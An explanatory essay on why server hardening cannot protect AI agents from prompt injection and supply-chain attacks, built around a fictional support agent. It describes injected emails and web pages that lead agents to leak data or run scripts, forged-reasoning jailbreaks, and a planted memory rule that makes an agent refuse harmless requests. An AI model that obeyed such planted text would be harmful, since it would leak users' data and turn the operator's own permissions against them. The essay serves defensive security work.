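# What server hardening cannot protect against for AI agents: prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

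## What server hardening does and what an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and update records. *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, lists what agents do beyond producing text: they run code, query business systems, update records, draft messages and carry out multi-step jobs. Agents often run on a server that their operator rents and maintains.

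Server hardening means configuring a server to keep outsiders out and limit what an intruder can do. Every server on the internet needs it, but it does not protect an AI agent against prompt injection or supply-chain attacks. In a prompt injection, text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A supply-chain attack comes through software or other components that the victim chose to install. Neither requires breaking into the server, because the harmful action runs with permissions the agent already has.

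### The measures and the attackers they stop

*Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out most of the standard hardening measures. It divides protections into those that remove weaknesses from the system and those that limit each authorised user to the functions they need, which is the principle of least privilege.

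Patching belongs to the first group. A patch is a change to installed software, often one that corrects a security flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes patching as a defense against the many people who search software for flaws and exploit them. The danger usually grows when a flaw becomes public, because more attackers then write code to exploit it. A server with the patch is safe from that code. Patching does not help against a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw the defenders do not yet know about.

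Closing inbound ports gives remote attackers fewer ways in. Programs that accept network connections listen on numbered ports, and any of these programs may have a bug or a weak default setting. CIS observes in its Control 4 that manufacturers ship systems with ease of use in mind, so a new server may have open ports and running services that its owner didn't request. Administrators uninstall unneeded services and set a firewall to block connections to all but the necessary ports. Scarfone and colleagues prefer uninstalling a service to disabling it, because an attacker who can change settings might turn it back on. They also recommend removing compilers and development tools, which a coding agent needs.

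Administrators usually log in to a rented server through Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for encrypted remote access. If the server accepts passwords, anyone who can reach it can use an automated tool to try one password after another. Scarfone and colleagues suggest lengthening the wait after each failure or locking the account after about three failures, though an attacker can use the lock to shut out the real owner by failing on purpose. Key-only login replaces the password with a pair of keys. The administrator keeps a private key, which is far too long to guess, and the server uses the matching public key to check the login.

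That stops people who guess, but not a thief with a copy of the key. According to NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, any user or process that has the private key can log in and act with the account's privileges. Keys for automated jobs usually sit unencrypted on disk, since nobody is present to type a passphrase. NIST therefore points out that a server can also accept a key only from certain addresses and restrict it to a particular command.

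The other measures matter mostly after an attacker has got in, for instance by exploiting a bug in a program that serves the public. On Linux the root account has full control of the system, so an attacker who takes over a program running as root controls the machine. Scarfone and colleagues give each server program its own account with few rights. Linux can also divide root's powers into "capabilities" that can be granted individually. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) illustrates this with ping, a small program for testing network connections. Ping once had to run as root to open a network socket, so a bug in it could give an attacker every privilege. If ping has only the one capability it needs, an attacker who exploits the same bug gains much less.

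File permissions apply the same idea to data. For each file, the operating system records which accounts may read, change or execute it. Restricting read and write access keeps a local user or a hijacked program from reading secrets or tampering with the system. Scarfone and colleagues recommend letting a server program read only the files its service requires.

Container isolation goes further and hides most of the machine from the program inside. NIST (2017) defines containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with the packaging of application software. The isolation comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls programs' access to files, devices and the network. Linux namespaces give each container its own file tree, process list and network connections, and control groups cap its memory and processor time. An intruder who takes over the program can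 damage what the container holds but should not be able to reach the host or neighbouring containers.

How much a container protects depends on its settings. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a sample configuration with a non-root account, no capabilities, a read-only root file system and a limit of 100 processes. Even with these settings, containers on one host share its kernel, and a kernel flaw could let an intruder escape the container. Operators concerned about this can use a virtual machine, which has its own kernel but runs somewhat slower.

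System-call filters make that escape harder. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. The standard Linux filter, seccomp, blocks calls a program doesn't need, so an intruder inside the container has fewer kernel flaws to try. The default filter in Docker, a widely used container program, blocks about 44 calls. Chandramouli recommends a stricter filter that permits only listed calls and kills any process that makes another.

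According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox", and developers have to control the flow of information by other means. A filter can check the values passed directly to a system call, but it cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory, where file names and network addresses are stored. It can therefore block all of a program's network connections, but it cannot allow some destinations and block others.

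Intrusion detection software monitors the server for signs of attack. One form, the file integrity checker, reports changes to critical system files, which can reveal an intruder. CIS classes host-based intrusion detection (safeguard *13.2*) under "Detect", meaning that the software raises an alarm and an administrator still has to respond. Some related products also block attacks they recognise. Because an intruder can erase the logs on a compromised machine, Scarfone and colleagues advise keeping a copy on a central logging server.

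### The attacker that hardening assumes

The measures above share a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and what they can do. The attacker is either an outsider with no authority on the server or an intruder who has gained a little and wants more. Most of the threats that Scarfone and colleagues list fit this description. Attackers exploit bugs to gain unauthorised access, read or alter information without permission, intercept unencrypted traffic, and use a captured server to attack others. The list also includes denial of service, in which the attacker floods or crashes a server without needing to enter it.

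Scarfone and colleagues consider people who already have access, such as a disgruntled employee or an administrator who forgets to disable a former colleague's account. Their main protection here is least privilege, which limits the harm an account can do by giving it only the rights its job requires. The account's holder can still misuse those rights.

In Chandramouli's stated threat model for containers, an attacker has exploited a flaw in the application, or a mistake in its configuration, and now tries to take over the host's kernel or the container runtime, the software that starts and manages containers. The measures protect the kernel and the runtime. Chandramouli puts insecure traits of the application itself out of scope, including its programming bugs, design flaws and "execution models", and on a server that runs an agent, the application is the agent.

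### How an agent works

Most server software follows paths that a programmer laid down in advance. Anthropic contrasts this with agents, which generate their actions as they go, from the goal and from the material in front of them. The work proceeds in a loop:

1. The surrounding software assembles a body of text and sends it to the model. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.
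2. The model returns text. This may be a finished answer, or it may be a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as which file to read or which command to run.
3. The software carries out the tool call. It may first apply permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such rules decide whether a call runs at once, waits for a person's approval or fails.
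4. The software adds the result to the text. The result might be the contents of a file, a web page, an email or an error message.
5. The software sends the longer text back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a finished answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model first requests the test's output, which the software fetches and adds to the text. It then requests the source file the output mentions, proposes an edit, and asks to run the test again. Each request depended on the previous result, not on an order someone had specified.

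The model only reads and produces text. The surrounding software opens files, runs commands and contacts outside services, using its own account on the server and whatever credentials the operator has given it. The results of these actions can include untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written. Some agents also store notes from one job and load them in the next, so text from an old email may influence work weeks later. CIS treats such memory as sensitive for this reason and advises operators to validate it before use.

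CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) reinterprets the organisation's existing general controls for the layer where an agent plans and calls tools. CIS says elsewhere that this is necessary because AI systems act with more autonomy than the designers of traditional controls had in mind.

### Packages, dependencies and container images

Agents, like nearly all modern software, consist largely of code that their operators did not write. A programmer who wants to read spreadsheets or query a database usually installs a package, a bundle of code that someone else has published. A program called a package manager downloads it from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program's dependencies are the packages it needs and the packages those need, so one installation can bring in dozens of components that the programmer has never looked at. A container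 image includes even more, because it holds the file system and configuration from which a container starts. According to Chandramouli, an image contains the application and the binaries and libraries beneath it, which developers mostly take from ready-made collections. They store the image in a registry, and each host downloads it from there. Supply-chain attacks depend on the fact that code from a package or an image runs with the rights of the program that loads it, no matter who wrote the code.

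### An example: the support agent at Larkfield

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells scheduling software. It rents a server, hardens it as described above, and installs an agent to help its small support team. The agent reads the support mailbox, searches the company's code repository for the cause of each reported fault, prepares a fix, and replies to the customer. To do this, it holds access tokens, which are strings of characters that services accept as proof of authority, much like passwords.

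| | Larkfield's agent and its server |
|---|---|
| Controls | Prompt patching; SSH login by key only; a firewall that refuses all inbound connections except SSH; restrictive file permissions; a container with a non-root account and a system-call filter; intrusion detection on the host |
| Permissions | Read the support mailbox; send mail from the company's address; read and change the code repository; run commands and install packages inside the container; open outbound web connections; use the access tokens for the mailbox and the repository |
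| Inputs | Larkfield's standing instructions; requests from staff; email from anyone who writes to support; files and comments in the repository; web pages; descriptions of tools; the output of commands and packages |

The firewall blocks customers from connecting to this server, but their emails still reach the model. The agent makes an outbound connection to the mail service, collects whatever has arrived and adds it to the text the model reads.

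Larkfield has had to depart from the strictest advice in several places. Anthropic's sample configuration gives the container no direct network access and lets the agent read code but not change it. Larkfield's agent has to change code and reach the mail service, the repository and the company that runs the model. It also needs the compilers and development tools that Scarfone and colleagues would remove. The tokens are stored in a file that the agent's account can read, because the agent's software has to present them to the mail service and the repository. Anthropic describes a safer arrangement, in which a separate program outside the container adds the credentials to each request, but Larkfield has not built one. Larkfield also has no egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a process may contact. Its firewall checks incoming connections but lets the agent open web connections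 to any address.

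## Why the server permits the harmful action

Larkfield's server can apply all its rules correctly and still let the agent send customer data to a stranger. Three premises explain why:

1. Host controls allow or block a request according to which account makes it and which resource it asks for.
2. The agent's account must have real permissions, or the agent is of no use.
3. Text or code from someone else can determine what that account asks for.

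If all three are true, the server allows any harmful request that falls within the agent's permissions.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

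Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare stored its billing records in SYSX too, and one user named the billing file as the one to receive the output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

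Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics under its own permission and debugging output on behalf of the user, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file. Making the compiler reject every file name in SYSX would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there, while rejecting only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files at risk. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two.

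*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. File permissions on Linux and other Unix-like systems work this way. A program that opens a file supplies the file's name but no credential, and the kernel allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. Larkfield's agent therefore uses the same authority whether it opens a file to fix a bug or because a stranger told it to by email.

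Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. (Linux uses the same word for something different, the separate powers of root.) Users would pass the compiler a capability for their own output file, and could not pass one for the billing records unless they had access to those records. This is harder to apply to an agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a capability for an entire email service still authorises far too much. They reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that applies the approach from the user's request through to the final action.

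Agents differ from the older deputies. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, and the user misdirected it through a file name. An agent chooses its actions based on the text it is given, with some randomness, and the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

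*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This differs from a break-in, where the attacker gets onto the server and issues commands there, and from an insider attack, where a person knowingly misuses their own access. It also does not require privilege escalation in the usual sense, where an account gains rights its administrator never gave it, as when an ordinary account becomes root. At Larkfield, the attacker has no account, the agent's rights stay the same, and every member of staff may be acting in good faith. The paper treats the theft of an access token as a separate threat, since the thief then uses the token from somewhere else.

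Some researchers count the confused deputy as a form of privilege escalation because the attacker benefits from rights they lack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it narrowly. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user, where (agent, target) ∈ R but (user, target) ∉ R. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up. A stranger's email falls outside this definition because the stranger is not an authenticated user, but the underlying fault is the same, because the system checks the agent's rights and not those of the person whose wishes the agent carries out.

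### A private file leaves Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's code repository contains a customer list that the developers use for testing. An attacker emails the support address a fault report with hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends a reply with the customer list attached. Suppose also that Larkfield has added a malware scanner to its other controls.

The agent collects its own mail, so the attacker makes no connection that the firewall could block. When the agent sends the reply, the firewall can check the mail server's address and port, but these are the same for every reply. Even a firewall that allowed connections only to approved services would have to allow the mail server, since the agent needs it to answer customers.

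Login control doesn't stop the harmful action either, because nobody logs in to the server and the rule about SSH keys never applies. The repository and the mail service check the agent's access tokens, which are valid. As Surapani and colleagues note, a valid token shows that a request comes from a known program, but not that the request fits the current task.

When the agent opens the customer list, the kernel checks whether the agent's account has permission to read the file. The account has read access to the repository because the agent needs to diagnose faults. Larkfield could deny access to this file, and should if the agent never needs it, but someone would have to notice the file first and do the same for every other sensitive file that developers add.

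The repository is inside the container, so the agent never crosses the container's boundary, and it needs no root privileges. It makes ordinary system calls to open a file, read it and send data over the network. The system-call filter has to permit these calls for the agent to work, and it cannot block them for just one file or recipient.

The malware scanner looks for known malicious programs or behaviour typical of them. The email is plain text, the customer list is harmless data, and the agent is software that Larkfield installed on purpose. The file integrity checker raises no alarm because reading a file does not change it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a similar scenario in which an agent summarises a forwarded email and sends credentials to an outside address. The firewall logs a normal response, the monitoring software records a normal process, and no malware signature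 matches.

Larkfield will have evidence only after the attacker has the list. The reply will be in the sent mail, and the logs may show which files the agent opened.

A malicious package could produce the same result without an email. Once the agent installs it, the package's code can read the same file and send it out through a connection the firewall permits. The scanner is more likely to detect this attack because there is a program to examine, but it may not recognise new code.

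Dividing the work among several agents can increase the risk. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, which requires only read access. One of the emails contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can identify the caller, but it cannot trace the request back to the email.

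### How well the premises hold up

Host controls use information beyond accounts and resources. A firewall also checks network addresses, and a system-call filter checks the type of call. None of this information includes the purpose of the request. Surapani and colleagues observe that a sandbox, which enforces limits on what a process can use, may stop a command that would delete the whole file system. It cannot determine whether the user's task requires sending a particular email.

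An administrator could try to write rules that consider the purpose of an action. Attribute-based access control, for instance, takes account of facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. But if the model is the only source for the purpose, the rule depends on the component that the attacker has influenced. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks close to the resource. Enforcement tied to the user's intent therefore needs mechanisms that ordinary host controls do not have.

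Least privilege does the most to weaken the second premise. Larkfield could let its agent read code but not change it, and have staff apply the fixes. It could also have the agent draft replies for a person to send. Surapani and colleagues would also restrict the details of each tool call, such as the recipient or the file, and the amount of data a tool returns to the model. Each limit reduces what an attacker can gain. David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, so the agent's permissions are a fair guide to the possible damage.

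Many operators grant agents far more access than necessary. Agents are valuable because they are flexible, and Surapani and colleagues think this tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. According to its documentation, the agent can run commands on the host without asking for approval by default in setups with a single trusted operator. The documentation describes this as a deliberate choice, not a vulnerability.

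But least privilege must still leave the agent the permissions its job requires. If Larkfield's agent could only read the support mailbox and reply to customers, it could still send one customer's correspondence to another. Neither permission is dangerous by itself, and the agent needs both. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that could neither act nor disclose anything private, or to one that read only material its operator had written and ran only trustworthy code, but neither kind of agent could run a support desk.

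There is direct evidence for the third premise. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the host operating system is sound and that attackers cannot get past its cryptographic login checks. One of the attackers it considers has no access to the system and can only plant content for the agent to read. Text embedded in a web page still made OpenClaw abandon the user's request and produce the attacker's chosen output. In another case, a false rule planted in the agent's memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. These demonstrations show that outside text can redirect an agent on a sound host, but they include no attack success rate, so they don't show how often it does. Malicious code is more dependable for the attacker because it can act without having to influence the model.

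### What hardening still stops

Hardening limits what happens after an agent follows an attacker's text. If the text leads Larkfield's agent to request another account's files, the kernel denies access. The agent also cannot change system settings that require root. An attacker might have the agent try a known kernel exploit, but it fails on a patched kernel. OpenClaw's developers recommend separate operating-system accounts or separate hosts for users who may be hostile to one another, and do not treat approval prompts as a substitute.

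Hardening also stops attackers who contact the agent's server directly, but in early 2026 many OpenClaw users lacked this protection. OpenClaw's gateway is a service with a web control panel where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. Someone who takes over the gateway can use whatever the agent can use. On 31 January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 instances exposed to the internet, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. In February, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reported 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave a figure above 135,000. The totals differ partly because adoption was growing quickly and partly because the scanners used different methods. Censys searched for web page titles, while SecurityScorecard's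 count of 40,214 relied on the control panel's browser tab icon.

Censys found that most exposed gateways still required a token. But Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight, found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token or password. Some owners had also put a proxy, a program that relays connections, in front of the gateway. Connections from the internet then appeared to come from the gateway's own machine, which could leave the gateway with no authentication.

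SecurityScorecard blames the default settings, which it says let the gateway accept connections from any network. Censys says the default allowed only local access. The two may disagree because the default depends on the type of installation. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation page, a regular installation accepts only local connections, but the container images default to an exposed setting.

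The consequences were those of an ordinary break-in. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control interfaces in January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, and gained root access inside the container by typing requests into the chat. SecurityScorecard also lists three serious software flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed on 29 January. One let an attacker take over the agent when its owner clicked a malicious link, even if the gateway accepted only local connections. The project adopted the name OpenClaw at about the time of the fixes, and only 22% of the exposed control panels carried that name, so most were probably running older, vulnerable versions.

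SecurityScorecard recommends standard hardening: installing updates, restricting the gateway to local connections, using a private network for remote access, setting a strong password and running the agent under an account without root privileges. These steps secure the exposed gateway, but the agent will still fetch web pages. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which text on a single malicious page caused OpenClaw to run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future prompts and let the attacker keep sending it commands. The attacker did not need to reach the gateway because the agent had requested the page itself.

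## What prompt injection is and why models are open to it

The malicious page in HiddenLayer's demonstration is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation with the model, as any visitor to a company's public chatbot can. David C gives another example of the indirect kind, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The applicant only has to send in the CV and needs no other access to the recruiter's system.

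Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. The attacker is normally the model's user, whereas an indirect injection turns the model against its user. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap when the attack is typed into a chat, and Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the attacker's text imitates a more trusted source, such as the developer's instructions.

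People can also lie to an agent. Suppose a customer falsely tells Larkfield's agent that they have paid an invoice, and the agent reopens their account. The agent is still following Larkfield's instructions, but it is acting on false information. Under the usual definition, this is fraud rather than prompt injection, because the customer made a false claim but gave the agent no instructions.

The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in the blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The typical target was a simple application that joined its developer's instructions and someone else's text into a single prompt. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper on attacks against real applications built around language models.

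### The comparison with SQL injection

The name recalls SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose Larkfield's website lets staff search for a customer by surname, and builds each command by pasting the surname into a ready-made line of SQL. Someone who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

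Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database works out what to do from the command alone, then treats the surname as a value to search for, even if it looks like SQL.

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Larkfield's standing instructions, a colleague's request and a stranger's email all go into that sequence. In December 2025, David C argued that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'".

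Developers have tried to add the missing boundary between instructions and data. They train models to prioritise trusted instructions, mark which parts of a prompt are data, and run detectors that look for injected text. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can make attacks harder, but it is "very possible" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. David C particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways, and warns buyers to be wary of any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection. Designers should aim to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

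SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Habits improved only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies now put language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

This argument is about how models are built, so it leaves open how well they can learn to tell instructions from data. Training might produce a distinction that nobody designed, and Ye and colleagues looked for one inside the models.

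### Roles and role confusion

The software around a model uses special markers to label each part of the input with a role: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies or the output of tools. Users normally cannot insert these markers. Developers train models to obey the user's text, rely on their own reasoning and treat tool output as information only. An email that Larkfield's agent fetches arrives as tool output, so a model that tracked roles reliably would never follow instructions in it, however they were worded.

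A model might also resist an attack only because the attack resembles one from training. This works until an attacker finds a new wording, but the two kinds of resistance look the same on a test made up of familiar attacks. An earlier study, *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined whether training teaches models to distinguish roles or merely to memorise known triggers.

Ye and colleagues built a "role probe" to separate the two. They took ordinary passages from web pages and made five versions of each, one with each role's markers around it. They ran these versions through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations which markers surrounded a token. Since the words were the same in all five versions, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. For any new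 text, it estimates how strongly the model represents each token as belonging to each role.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals are public. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's messages and the model's replies scored 5% or less. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every marker, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The style of writing produced the same internal signal as the markers, and when the two conflicted, the signal matched the style.

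An injected command creates the same conflict because it reads like a user's request but is labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

They then tested whether this confusion affects behaviour. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard test and added after each a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. With this forged reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with about 60% of the requests on average, compared with at most 4% under ordinary attacks. Absurd justifications, such as the claim that the rules permitted drug synthesis because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible ones.

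Next, another model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. The average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%. According to Ye and colleagues, replacing a single two-word phrase common in such reasoning lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. If the attacks had worked mainly because of their arguments, changing the style should have made little difference.

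That fall applies to harmful requests typed into a chat, which differ from commands hidden in a web page. To test hidden commands, the researchers tried 212 ways of introducing a fixed instruction to send out a secret file, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They placed each version in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The attack succeeded more often when the probe gave the command a higher score as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

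Probes need access to a model's internals, and Ye and colleagues used them on only four open models of moderate size. They report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to discount any text that resembles reasoning, including their own reasoning, without getting better at identifying where text came from. Confirming this would require probing the closed models.

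### Two impossibility arguments

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a future model that perfectly tracked the source of every word would still be open to attack, because agents often have good reason to act on what outsiders write. In one of the paper's examples, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should grant the refund depends on whether the approval is real, and nothing in the email is disguised as an order to the model. An agent that ignored all such statements would be safe from the false ones, but it would also reject legitimate refunds.

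One paper applies contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to prompt injection. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms on which it may be shared. An attacker misstates one of these so that a forbidden action seems proper. In the paper's tests, the most common successful tactic was to invent an earlier message in which the user authorised the action. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector made by Meta, did about as well as chance at separating pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed authority. This is unsurprising, since an email alone cannot show whether the claim is true.

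The formal version of the argument is short. Let *a* be an action, such as sending a customer's data to a new address. In one state of the world, *w*⁺, the customer has really asked for this and the action is appropriate. In another, *w*⁻, an attacker wrote the request and the action is inappropriate. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same things in both states, including its memory, the history of the conversation and the results of every check it has made. It must then take the action with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its chance of wrongly acting in *w*⁻ is *p*, its chance of wrongly refusing in *w*⁺ is 1 − *p*, and

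*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation is certain to make one of them.

A human clerk with the same information would be in the same position. The argument depends on such pairs of states existing, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that they exist in every deployment. Verification removes some of them. A cryptographic signature can confirm who sent a message, the company's records can confirm an approval, and the agent can ask its user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that each check covers only some claims while attackers can keep inventing others, and that the problem will grow as agents work with less supervision.

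That is plausible for an agent with a broad job, but less so for a narrow one. Larkfield could have its software send data exports only to the address already on the customer's account. No email could then redirect an export, though staff would have to handle genuine changes of address.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a different result, about a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They give every possible prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's behaviour departs from what is acceptable, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The defence, or wrapper, turns *x* into *D*(*x*). A designer might want it to have three properties:

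- Continuity: similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

No wrapper can have all three if *f* is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not divide into separate pieces. (The proof, which Bhatt and colleagues checked by computer, also needs a technical condition that any two prompts can be separated by neighbourhoods.)

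In the simplest case, prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so *D*(0.5) must equal 0.5 because *D* is continuous. That prompt still scores at the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. A wrapper that changed every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 would be complete and would leave all safe prompts unchanged, but it would be discontinuous at 0.5. Under further conditions, chiefly that the score rises steeply compared with how much the wrapper can lower it, a region of prompts beyond the threshold stays unsafe.

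Giving up continuity has few practical drawbacks. A filter that accepts some messages and rejects others is discontinuous, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude such filters from their theorem. They also exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output and human review.

The main theorem also needs a connected space, but real text is discrete. For a finite set of prompts, they show that a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces an attack with a harmless message does this by design. They also acknowledge that the main result can be "true but harmless", for example if the model politely refuses at the threshold. Their experiments varied the indirectness of requests for unsafe content and the authority claimed in them, so the results offer little direct evidence about agents that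 read hostile documents.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result is the harder of the two to work around. A filter that rejects every doubtful email avoids the trilemma, but it will still reject genuine emails that look the same as false ones.

### Whether a low rate is enough

Neither result shows that attacks must succeed often. An operator can reply that no security measure is perfect, and an agent that fails once in a million messages is safe enough. Some evidence supports this view. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, and reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in Claude Code.

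The attack success rate a defender can accept depends partly on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Even if the 720 failed attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, they would be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%.

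Attackers also learn from their failures, so a rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for the next. In a public challenge, 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent. Every attempt failed, but Willison cautions that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail too.

The harm one successful injection can do matters as much as how often injections succeed. Willison would still not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. At Larkfield, a small failure rate may be tolerable if the worst result is a foolish reply to a customer, but it is much harder to accept if one failure leaks the customer list.

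### Hard cases for the definition

Prompt injection as usually defined involves an attacker, some instructions and a model that follows them. Some incidents lack one of these.

Suppose a setup guide in Larkfield's repository recommends a package whose author has since abandoned it. The agent follows the guide and the build fails. This is a mistake, not prompt injection, because a colleague wrote the guide honestly and nobody is attacking. If a criminal later takes over the package's name, the same recommendation will lead the agent to malicious code. That is a supply-chain attack, not prompt injection, because the attacker controls the package but wrote none of the text the agent followed.

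Willison describes a version with a hostile author. The documentation of a malicious package tells developers to fetch some files with a second program before they run the tests, and that program steals data. This does count as prompt injection, since an attacker wrote the instructions for the agent to follow. Yet they look like ordinary setup steps, and a human developer might follow them too. The agent cannot tell from the wording whether the author was honest, so the two guides are a practical example of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's indistinguishable states. Willison doubts that Claude Code's automatic checks could protect against this attack.

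An environment can also mislead an agent without instructing it. In August 2026, Willison wrote about an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran some code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive without the agent detecting it. A reader objected that the agent had not followed any malicious instructions. Willison agreed, and now calls this a "confused environment attack". A detector for injected instructions would find none, but the malicious file would still run with the agent's permissions.

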